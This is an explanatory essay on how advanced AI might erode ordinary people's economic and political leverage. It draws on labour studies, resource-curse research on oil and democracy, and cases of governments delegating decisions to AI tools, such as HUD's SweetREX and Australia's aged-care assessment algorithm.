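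Drago and Laine predicted something like this in April 2025, a few months before the study's first version. They expected companies to stop hiring junior staff, then lay them off, and finally replace managers. The payroll data fit the start of that sequence, but there is no sign yet of the rest.

It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who compared changes over time between groups that AI affected to different degrees (a difference-in-differences design). They concluded that AI adoption was not the main reason for the fall in early-career employment in Denmark. The paper also cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment and total pay rose on average in sectors more exposed to AI, but fell where AI replaced workers more directly.

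Timing is another difficulty, and it is the main objection in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). SIEPR dates the weaker hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain to 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. By then, interest rates had risen sharply and many technology companies were ending a hiring boom.

Studies that find no effect have limits too. A study that can detect only employment falls of 5% or more could easily miss a fall of 2%. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) is about this problem. In November, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described "relatively little displacement" so far but saw signs that AI was replacing labour in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers, Reuters reported.

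Real hourly compensation rose by 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but it has not yet reduced the economic influence of workers as a whole by much. This is only mildly reassuring about the future, because wages also grow at first in Korinek and Suh's scenario where full automation takes 20 years.

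### Who would own and direct the machines?

If wages did dwindle, people would have to rely much more on what they owned. Drago and Laine argue that the rich would then gain power as well as income. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today, because it is scarce, investors struggle to recognise it, and the most gifted people often have their own aims. But anyone with enough money could run copies of a brilliant AI researcher. The entrepreneurs who displaced England's landed aristocracy had abilities that the landowners could not buy, but future newcomers might not have that advantage.

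Drago and Laine conclude that whoever holds capital when AI replaces labour will have a permanent advantage. Their best case is a "more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", where everyone lives well but few can change anything beyond their own circle. "Permanent" seems too strong for any particular fortune, because rich investors would still compete, and some would back the wrong company or divide their wealth among many heirs. But this would mostly move money between owners, which would do little for people who own nothing.

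It also matters which assets people own. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns while it is scarce, and ordinary returns once firms have built enough of it. Barr similarly thought that competition could turn AI into "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", which would help small businesses and spread the gains. Otherwise, Barr thought, the gains would flow to investors in a handful of winning companies. But cheap AI would not make human labour scarce again, and the landowners Korinek and Stiglitz describe could still collect much of the benefit.

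*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a far more concentrated outcome, in which governments that fear foreign rivals and badly need growth give AI companies their own favourable laws, and the companies absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics. The companies can then put pressure on a whole country as strikers do on an employer, by withdrawing services it can't manage without. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but extreme risk. The concentration depends on the leading companies staying well ahead of cheaper competitors. Carvalho also doubts that growth would follow, because people who expected to lose to AI might stop learning skills, and output could shrink.

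Wider share ownership would not preserve people's influence if they could not direct the companies they owned. A pensioner may own shares in AI companies through her pension fund without knowing which ones, and the fund's managers usually cast the votes. The companies might leave investment decisions to AI systems to keep up with faster rivals. Kulveit and colleagues add that financial markets could become too fast for people to take part in, and that some AI systems might effectively own themselves.

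In the worked example, a larger dividend would let households spend more than 200 but give them no say over the rest. Voting shares might give them some say, if managers had to follow the votes. People without shares would depend on the part of the 150 paid as transfers, and a government would set that amount.

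## Would a state that no longer needs its citizens still answer to them?

If most people lived on payments from the state, their security would depend on why the state was paying. According to an old argument, people won political rights because rulers needed them to pay taxes, fight wars and run the administration. People could withhold their money and service, so rulers offered them parliaments, courts and eventually votes in exchange. AI could one day supply the revenue and do the work of soldiers and officials, and rulers would then have much less reason to bargain with citizens.

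### Taxpayers

The argument about taxes comes from the history of early modern Europe. Wars became more expensive, and kings could no longer pay for them with rents from their land and the sale of offices. They began to tax their subjects systematically, the subjects resisted, and some rulers gave them a say in government to get the money. Critics think this account makes taxation sound too much like a contract, since rulers also collected taxes by force.

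Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, tested part of the argument in Kananga, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government launched its first citywide campaign to collect property tax from ordinary residents, and it chose at random which of 356 neighbourhoods its collectors would visit door to door. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents of the visited neighbourhoods also became about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Taking part cost the average participant roughly a day's household income in travel and lost time.

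Residents on the register were more likely to take part, but those who had paid the tax took part no more than those who had not. Many people at the meetings offered to pay later if the government first provided better services. One complained that erosion threatened the neighbourhood and asked, "so why should we pay?" People whom the state never asks for money can't threaten to withhold it.

Weigel's experiment shows that taxation led people to demand more, but not that they received it. It is also unclear whether taxes prompt stronger demands than other public revenue does. *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* bases its finding on identical experiments with representative samples of Ghanaians and Ugandans. Many people seem to feel that public money belongs to them wherever it comes from, and value-added tax hides much of what they pay. The kind of tax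 may matter more. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared countries and found that taxation improves accountability mainly when it is direct. In their experiments in Uganda, hidden taxes gave people only a limited sense that the budget was theirs.

Most citizens would notice a tax on AI companies' profits even less than they notice value-added tax. They might still think of the money as theirs and demand a say in how the government spends it. But they would have little leverage, because a government funded by company taxes loses almost nothing when citizens refuse to pay. Even if it gave everyone an allowance and then taxed their shopping, a tax strike would only withhold some of the money the state had just handed out.

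### Soldiers and police

A ruler who orders troops to use force against protesters today takes a risk, because the soldiers may have relatives in the crowd and may refuse. In March 1917, regiments in Petrograd began to mutiny the day after troops fired on demonstrators, and the tsar abdicated within the week. Soldiers do not always refuse, however, in time or in large enough numbers. In 1989 a Chinese general declined to lead troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the government found other commanders who would.

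An armed drone carries out any order that its makers haven't designed it to reject, and whoever controls its software may be able to remove those limits. Automated forces would still need programmers, mechanics and electricity, so some people could still obstruct them. But a few thousand specialists are easier to pay well and to watch than an army of conscripts. Automated policing would also remove a weaker check on the state, the discretion of individual officers. An officer can ignore a peaceful march that breaks some minor rule, whereas a camera system might identify and fine everyone there.

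Iran's revolution shows that even a government with plenty of money can fall when its army stops defending it. The Shah spent much of the country's oil income on the military. But he "did not rule through, or in alliance with, any independent social class", as the political scientist Theda Skocpol observed in a passage quoted in Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. In February 1979, after a year of mass protest, the army's commanders declared themselves neutral and the monarchy fell. Oil had made the Shah less dependent on taxpayers but no less dependent on soldiers, while a ruler with AI might need neither.

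### Officials

Officials can obstruct a ruler by delaying, leaking or resigning. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office. A third official then dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals caused an uproar, and Nixon resigned ten months later.

An automated ministry might have carried out the order within seconds, leaving nobody to resign. Staff can also check less dramatic decisions. A government that wants to stop paying benefits to an unpopular minority needs many clerks to apply the new rule, and some of them will object or talk to journalists. Automation could remove this check even if ministers still made every decision themselves, so the problem is separate from officials deferring to AI advice.

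Human officials also take bribes, and they have obstructed elected reformers as well as would-be tyrants. An administration that reliably carried out an elected government's policies would in one way be more democratic than today's, but it would obey a government that had stopped holding fair elections just as reliably.

### The intelligence curse

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine combine these losses into a single forecast. They assume that powerful actors (states, companies and other large organisations) look after people because people bring in money, usually as taxes or profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting.

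Much ordinary policy has a financial motive. A state collects more tax when its people earn more, so it builds schools and roads and runs courts that protect small businesses. Similarly, technology companies do their engineers' laundry, which hardly raises revenue but may keep an engineer from leaving for a competitor. If AI could do the work better and more cheaply, these investments would no longer pay off. Drago and Laine doubt that some jobs would be safe just because people will always want a human to do them. They accept that most parents would want a human teacher, but expect that nobody with money would have a reason to fund the school.

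Drago and Laine's model is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens' work. Such states often neglect their people, and political scientists call this and related harms the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet nearly three in four Congolese lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine think advanced AI is more like oil than like the steam engine, because it takes immense capital to develop and a few companies and governments will probably control it. They expect the AI version of the curse to be worse, for two reasons. Oil eventually runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop its people's skills, but AI doesn't run out. Oil states also still need some workers, soldiers and officials, whom a state with advanced AI might not need.

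The Intelligence Curse predicts that states will tax AI companies more and more, then spend the money on whatever helps those companies grow. A state that spent it on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could fall behind its rivals. Production would increasingly serve what governments, companies and very rich individuals want to do, such as hold territory or settle Mars.

Anyone can check this forecast by looking at where governments get their revenue. Drago and Laine say that the curse is taking hold when other countries' revenues begin to look like those of resource-rich states. Resources supply about 30% of revenue in Norway, about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 75% in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. But Norwegians are among the best-governed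 people in the world, so the indicator can at most show which states are exposed to the temptation, not which ones give in.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a more revealing pair. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades, and both had a resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Oman reduced child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010, down from 263. To explain the difference, the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did.

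If this is right, a ruler's need for taxes may matter less than his fear of his people. Neither ruler needed his people's money, but one had reason to fear them. Drago and Laine doubt that such fear would protect anyone for long once AI is advanced, because a state could detect nearly every serious threat ahead of time and defeat an armed uprising with cheap autonomous drones. The forecast for autocracies therefore depends heavily on automated security forces, and there is little evidence about those from oil states.

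### What oil does to democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the link between oil and autocracy with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. In simplified form, the model was

democracy now = a + b × oil exports + c × income + d × democracy five years ago + other factors.

Here democracy is a score from 0 to 10, oil exports are measured five years earlier, as a percentage of the economy, and income is on a logarithmic scale. The other factors include exports of other minerals, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the year. Ross estimated b at about −0.035. For a state where oil exports equalled 45% of the economy, as in Angola or Nigeria in the mid-1990s, this implies a loss of about 1.5 points on the democracy score.

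The damage was much smaller in richer countries. Suppose prospectors find oil worth $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people. In Ross's model, the country loses 0.93 points over five years if its income per person was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Oil discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Ross then tested possible explanations. If oil weakens democracy because oil states tax people less, the estimated effect of oil should shrink once the model includes taxes. It shrank by 17%, so low taxation may explain part of the effect but probably not most of it. Higher taxes were also associated with more democracy, but the association faded within two or three years. Including military spending reduced the effect of oil by 6%, and that result was statistically weak. Ross also quotes John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist,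 who found that heavy taxation in the region had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

These tests apply imperfectly to AI, because Ross's measure of taxation combines personal and corporate taxes. A government funded entirely by taxes on three AI companies would count as taxing heavily, even though it did not tax its citizens.

A more basic difficulty is that oil states may differ from other countries for reasons unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia might have been a monarchy without it. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore compared countries with themselves over time, using data going back to 1800, to see whether Venezuela, for instance, became less democratic as it relied more on oil. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, they found only eight that might fit a resource curse. In 19 countries, democracy and resource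 wealth tended to rise together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no curse when they used statistical models that controlled for each country's permanent characteristics. Ten years earlier, Ross had reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was not statistically significant in a model of this kind.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts. According to one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The table shows how likely a country was to become democratic in a given year.

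| Period and definition of an oil producer | Other countries | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980, over $100 of oil per person | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002, over $100 of oil per person | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| 1981–2002, over $500 of oil per person | 3.51% | 0.74% |

Andersen and Ross also criticise how Haber and Menaldo read the histories of individual countries. Oil states became slightly more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil made much more progress in the same years. An oil state's own history can therefore look like evidence against a curse even if oil slowed its move towards democracy.

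Andersen and Ross found the curse even when they used Haber and Menaldo's type of model, provided they let the effect of oil change around 1980. The effect was fairly small. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person, a large difference between countries, lowered a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years, or by 4.7 points if the change is dated to 1984. Andersen and Ross think these averages understate the effect on autocracies, because other studies find that oil keeps autocrats in power but has no average effect on democracies. They say they cannot prove that government control of the profits caused the change.

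If AI profits affected politics as oil profits have, the AI industry today would resemble the oil industry before the 1970s, when companies kept most of the profits. The political danger would grow when governments took a larger share. *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2018) supports this reading. Using better data on government revenue, it found a large resource curse that came from changes in what governments received, not from resource income itself. A tax on AI profits could therefore pay for pensions and hospitals in a democracy, but it might also help an autocrat stay in power.

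By 2015, hundreds of studies had examined the political resource curse (Ross, 2015, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*). *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results available at the time and found that oil was associated with less democracy overall, though the link varied considerably across regions and institutions. Smith and Waldner are more sceptical, arguing that the curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They add that even there the evidence suffers from survivorship bias, meaning roughly that similar places that did not last as separate states are missing from the data. Elsewhere oil may even have helped. It arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and both Mexico and Indonesia became democratic while they were major oil producers.

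Schmoll and Swenson acknowledge in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that researchers still disagree about whether a general resource curse exists. But they see substantial evidence that large oil revenues stabilise authoritarian rule, because rulers can pay off their opponents or repress them. This supports a narrower warning about AI than Drago and Laine's. AI might make dictatorships harder to remove, but the evidence on oil gives little reason to expect established democracies to fail simply because their revenue no longer comes from their citizens.

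### Norway and Guyana

When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an active press. It put the money into a public fund that is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to Norway's finance ministry, has warned that other countries may find this hard to copy because so much was already in place. According to Drago and Laine, Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

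This is encouraging for existing democracies, but the Norwegian government still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff their own army, courts and ministries. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a windfall well while it still needs its people, but no country has yet shown what happens when a democracy no longer needs them.

Guyana is a harder case, because its democracy was fragile when ExxonMobil found oil off its coast in 2015. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) examines it as a country where the resource curse should appear if it appears anywhere. Oil now supplies over 37% of government revenue, and the budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. In 2020 the ruling party lost an election and refused for five months to give up power. Swenson and Schmoll nonetheless conclude, from interviews, official documents and the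 country's history, that oil did not cause the crisis. They blame both winner-take-all elections, in a country long divided between citizens of Indian and African descent, and party leaders' weak commitment to democracy. Guyana's politicians had behaved similarly before there was oil money. It is still early, though, since commercial production began only in 2019.

### Votes, constitutions and taxes

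Pensioners keep their income without working, partly because they vote. This is hard to explain if governments care only about productive people, but Drago and Laine can account for it, since their second reason for governments to look after people is that people can remove them. A whole population without jobs might then do as well as pensioners do now. Many democracies also pay for the lifelong care of people with severe disabilities, who are too few to decide elections. This suggests that voters and officials sometimes act out of concern for others, which Drago and Laine largely leave out.

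But votes protect people only if governments leave office when they lose. In Guyana, the losing president gave way after pressure at home and from abroad. A leader in that position has to wonder whether soldiers will keep obeying and officials will keep signing documents. A leader with automated forces and ministries would have less to worry about, and so less reason to give way. The pensioners' influence therefore depends partly on soldiers and officials who could refuse to cooperate.

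Rights can also outlast the reasons for granting them, because rulers rarely check whether old bargains still benefit them. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, when campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The government stopped drafting soldiers two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. By then it was in the constitution, politicians had begun to compete for young voters, and most people saw it as normal.

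The example has limits, because the government still needed young Americans as taxpayers and as volunteers for its army, whereas AI might remove several kinds of dependence within a few decades. A constitution also relies on judges, officials and police to enforce it. It could delay a government that wanted to take away people's rights, perhaps for generations, but not if nobody with power was willing to defend it.

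Elected governments could also tax AI profits and spend the money on their citizens. Drago and Laine reply that competition between states would punish any that did. This seems too strong. Rich countries have competed for companies and military power for decades, yet by Weigel's figures they collect about 40% of their output in tax, much of which goes to people who do not work. Rivalry might become fiercer if AI determined who won wars, but a much richer country could probably afford its defence and a generous welfare state.

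Access to the profits is a more serious obstacle for most of the world. The leading AI companies are based in a few countries. A government elsewhere might lose its income tax revenue as software replaced local workers, and it would be unable to tax the profits from that software because they were earned abroad.

Even governments that could tax AI companies would come to depend on them. If taxpayers gain influence because rulers need their money, a state that drew most of its revenue from a handful of companies would have to listen to those companies first. Conversely, according to research that Ross cites, the discovery of oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the traditional merchant class. The rulers no longer needed the merchants' money, though the merchants were presumably still rich.

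### Living on a guaranteed income

If an elected government used taxes on AI to pay every adult a generous monthly income, it could protect living standards completely. The income would also give some people more freedom than they have now, since a badly paid worker could leave a bullying employer and would have time to attend council meetings or organise a protest.

A worker who falls out with one employer today can look for another, but in a country without jobs the government would be the only payer. It could suspend payments to people who joined an illegal demonstration, and an automated system could do this the same evening. Knowing this, people might keep quiet even if the government never did it. Philosophers call this domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, whether or not it does.

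Officials can easily use the payment to punish one person if they assess each claim separately and attach conditions. They can't do this if everyone automatically receives the same amount, because any cut would apply to everyone and the government would face an angry population all at once. A law guaranteeing the amount would also help, though legislators can change laws.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that this was legal. Many Alaskans were furious. Walker withdrew from the 2018 election after concluding he could not win. The winner had promised to restore the full dividend, but the legislature did not restore it. Most Alaskans had wages or other income to fall back on, and they had at least been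 able to force out the governor who made the cut. People who lived on such a payment would depend on elections still deciding what was in the budget.

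## How could decisions pass to AI while elections and officials remain?

Elections settle who governs, but officials make millions of decisions that elections don't settle, such as how long a landlord may leave a flat without heating or how many hours of help a frail widow gets each week. Officials could pass most of these decisions to AI systems without cancelling a vote or dismissing anyone. They would keep their formal authority, since each decision would still need a signature, but their effective influence would depend on how much was still undecided when they signed.

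### One housing rule, stage by stage

Suppose a housing ministry is considering a rule on how quickly landlords must repair broken heating.

| Stage | What AI could take over | What the human signature would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Sorting tenants' complaints and putting heating near the top of the list | Whether to act on the list, but rarely what the software left off it |
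| Gathering evidence | Finding studies and laws, and summarising public comments | Whether to ask for more |
| Ranking options | Estimating costs and recommending a 48-hour deadline | Which of the listed options to take |
| Drafting | Writing the rule and its legal justification | Changes to the wording |
| Approving | Writing the minister's brief | Whether the rule becomes law |
| Applying | Checking repair records and issuing fines | Disputed or unusual cases |
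| Hearing appeals | Summarising the file and proposing a ruling | The outcome, if the judge reads beyond the summary |

The minister's legal power is greatest at the fifth stage, when she can refuse to sign. But if the software compared forty combinations of deadlines and fines and her brief describes only three, she won't see the other thirty-seven unless she thinks to ask for them. A signature shows who is accountable for a decision but not who shaped it, as a company executive writes about business in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026).

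Ministers have always depended on advisers who choose what to leave out, so this is partly an old problem. But a minister who distrusts one department's advice can ask another, whose staff may well disagree. If both departments use the same AI model, the second opinion may do little more than repeat the first.

Something close to this has happened at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). In the summer of 2025 DOGE, the cost-cutting office set up under President Trump, offered HUD a tool called SweetREX that would use a language model to review all the department's regulations. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* describes the plan using documents that the legal group Democracy Forward obtained.

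The president set the goal by ordering agencies to cut regulation. The software then compared each section of HUD's rules with the law and recommended keeping it or deleting all or part of it. Staff responded in a spreadsheet. The software would then draft the proposal, group public comments that made similar arguments, and write the final rule using the arguments that lawyers selected.

The staff instructions in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) promised reviewers full control over which regulations stayed, but made deletion "the default case". A reviewer could accept a recommendation to delete a section by selecting "agree". To keep the section, she had to write three or four sentences explaining why it was essential. Deleting a section that the software would have kept required only about one sentence. A reviewer with hundreds of sections to assess would probably keep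 fewer of them than if both choices had taken the same effort.

HUD used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, and one employee said it made several errors. A HUD spokesperson said the aim was not to replace the judgement of staff, The Daily Beast reported. It is unclear whether any rule has changed as a result. FedScoop's source could not tell from the documents, and HUD's public list of AI uses does not include SweetREX.

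If the tool did shift influence, much of it probably went from career staff to the people who wrote its instructions, which ran to more than 8,000 words. Those people worked for an elected president who wanted fewer regulations, so some voters may feel they gained control. But the criteria in the instructions went beyond questions of law. One was whether a rule's costs to private parties appeared to outweigh its public benefits, the kind of question people normally argue about in public.

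### Why institutions delegate when their members would rather not

Two hypothetical neighbouring cities, Westville and Eastville, compete for house-builders. Each can either have planners review every building application or let an AI system approve applications within minutes. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each city.

| | Eastville keeps human review | Eastville delegates |
|---|---|---|
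| Westville keeps human review | Westville 3, Eastville 3 | Westville 1, Eastville 4 |
| Westville delegates | Westville 4, Eastville 1 | Westville 2, Eastville 2 |

If Eastville keeps its planners, Westville gets 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping its own, because builders move to the faster city. If Eastville delegates, Westville gets 2 by delegating and 1 by keeping its planners. Westville therefore does better by delegating whatever Eastville does, and the same reasoning applies to Eastville. Both delegate and get 2, although both would have got 3 if they had kept their planners. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

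If one entry changes so that both cities get 5 when both delegate, each city still does better by delegating whatever the other does, but both now end up better off than before they delegated. This might happen if the AI system spots dangerous designs that tired planners miss. In both cases, an observer would see two cities replacing their planners and explaining that they had to keep up.

Other evidence could distinguish the two cases. If the cities could sign a binding agreement to keep human review, both would want to sign it in the first case and neither would in the second. A remote city with no rival would keep its planners in the first case, since it has no neighbour to win builders from, but would replace them in the second. Researchers could also check whether the benefits last, as they would in the second case. In the first, an early adopter would lose its advantage once its neighbour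 followed, and both cities would be left with worse buildings or angrier residents.

Handing a city's decisions to AI could benefit its officials but harm its residents, so any assessment would need to specify whose results it measures. For example, a mayor may count fast permits as a success while residents lose their only chance to object to a tower block.

Government departments face less competition than companies do, since a slow ministry is rarely shut down. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to adopt AI anyway, to keep up with foreign rivals, to save money, and to have administrators that don't take bribes or build their own power base. Growing workloads may push them to adopt it sooner. According to Boughey's *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI tools that write text have sharply increased the work of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.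 When anyone can produce a forty-page complaint in a minute, a tribunal whose staff read every page will fall behind, even if it has no rival and its members dislike AI.

Staff cuts also push decisions toward AI. The US Department of Transportation lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, in about a year. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough". At a demonstration for staff, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing, and one employee concluded that staff would become proofreaders. Another official said at a conference that many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down.

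### Policy myopia

The "choke point" remark resembles a theory in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026). Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting slower, less visible dangers. Sahoo imagines AI systems that direct a government's attention to whatever is most alarming. Each alarm calls for a fast response, so officials come to see slow human deliberation as a hindrance and bypass it. As the experts who did the deliberating leave or lose their standing, fewer people can challenge the systems' recommendations, and the government delegates more. Elections continue in this scenario, but representatives ratify what the systems propose.

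Sahoo expresses the decline as an equation. If C is people's capacity to challenge AI recommendations, then

C next year = C this year × (1 − δD − α).

In Sahoo's model, delegation wears down a government's capacity each year at a rate δ multiplied by D, the share of decisions made without human deliberation. Capacity falls by a further α in years when nobody uses it. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, so a government that delegates everything loses 17% of its capacity each year and has about 16% left after ten years. One that delegates half its decisions but keeps its experts practising loses 4% a year and still has about two-thirds left.

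With these values, Sahoo finds that the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. Other values give 8 to 50 years. The model assumes this irreversibility, because its equation has no term for hiring, training or learning, so capacity can never rise. Sahoo treats the constant end point as a sign that the result is robust, but the equation takes capacity towards zero whatever the values, as long as a government goes on delegating a fixed share of its decisions.

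The values come from research on other subjects, including prison privatisation, Pentagon contracting and human memory. Sahoo's one historical test is the US federal budget, where spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover after the financial crisis. Sahoo says this was a fall from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. Even if the dollar figures are sound, politicians and officials set those budgets, not AI systems, so the figures would show that governments neglect prevention without AI.

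Sahoo acknowledges some of these limits, such as the single country and the uncertain values. The theory is most useful as a list of signs to look for, such as officials challenging AI recommendations less often over time.

### What have governments handed over so far?

Most uses of AI that governments have disclosed are in the middle stages of a decision. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that American agencies are developing tools to sort public comments, and that the Treasury has reported one that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the paperwork. Officials and judges can reject these drafts. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions agencies took with AI. American law requires agencies to give reasons for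 their rules, and an agency may struggle to defend reasoning that none of its staff did.

Politicians use AI too. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. The next month the US House of Representatives announced that its staff would get Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and Albania's government named an AI system, Diella, as its "minister" for public procurement. The decree appointing Diella left the prime minister responsible for it. A human can overrule the software in all of these cases, but there is no record of how often people accept its suggestions unchanged.

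The British justice ministry's AI programme is meant to save staff time, not to decide cases. According to Civil Service World's *Lammy* (2026), the deputy prime minister promised that it would save thousands of days of work and reduce court delays. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) argues that officials should use such tools and can learn to use them well. But the Open Rights Group, in *MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, describes the British state's use of AI as opaque and unaccountable, and MPs from three parties have supported its call for regulation.

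Benefit offices provide the clearest example of software that makes the decision itself. When older Australians apply for subsidised care at home, an assessor enters their answers to a set of questions into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which calculates how much support they get. Since 1 November 2025 the assessor has had no power to change the result, and one senator asked what the assessors were for, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The tool is a classification algorithm, much less capable than a modern AI agent, so its capability doesn't explain why officials deferred to it. The elected government removed the assessors' power to override it in the 2024–25 budget, and health officials later told senators that nobody had consulted the public on the final algorithm, as The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older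 Aussies* reports.

The responsible minister, Sam Rae, told critics in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). This is accurate, but an assessor who supplies the facts and can't question the conclusion has very little influence over the result, though she may still be blamed for it. When families complained about wrong results, the health department said that assessors had made the mistakes, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*.

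HelloCare (2026) reported that the government has also cited the low number of formal reviews. The number could be low because most results are right, or because people who are ill and in their eighties seldom appeal. Ageing Australia, an industry body, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*.

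In April the national ombudsman began an investigation, which the Australian Human Rights Commission supported (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). The Senate then passed a bill to restore the override, although the governing party voted against it. Rae promised a new form of human oversight for contested decisions, but the opposition replied that only a law could guarantee it (Egan, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, 2 July 2026).

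Eight months after assessors lost the power to override the algorithm, elected representatives had forced the government to reverse at least part of the change. It helped that the harm was easy to see and that assessors who had recently made these decisions themselves could say when the algorithm was wrong. Neither would be true if a system left options out of a minister's brief without the minister knowing.

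### Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

Restoring the override will help older Australians only if assessors use it well. Elsewhere, a tool called Avola analyses benefit claims and a caseworker makes the final decision. But *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) points out that she may trust Avola because she thinks it simply applies the law, and that someone may wrongly lose a benefit if she misses a mistake.

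Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes several studies of it. In a 1999 study, people doing a flight task followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer.

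Whether people correct AI seems to depend a good deal on the effort required. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, as did people who liked AI. HUD's reviewers also had to do extra work to keep a section that the software had marked for deletion.

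The size of the bias varies. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants first identified something themselves and then saw an AI's advice. The rate of switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among people at West Point, the US military academy. These rates are fairly low, perhaps because everyone had to commit to an answer first, whereas busy officials usually see the recommendation before forming a view. The experiment also did not test whether people overlook problems that the AI fails to mention, which may be the more common mistake in government.

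*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. The bias was much weaker when experts did tasks resembling their real jobs, and all four studies that found no bias tested experts in this way. This is encouraging for decisions made by judges and doctors, but less so for those made by clerks who, like the online workers, have reason to hurry.

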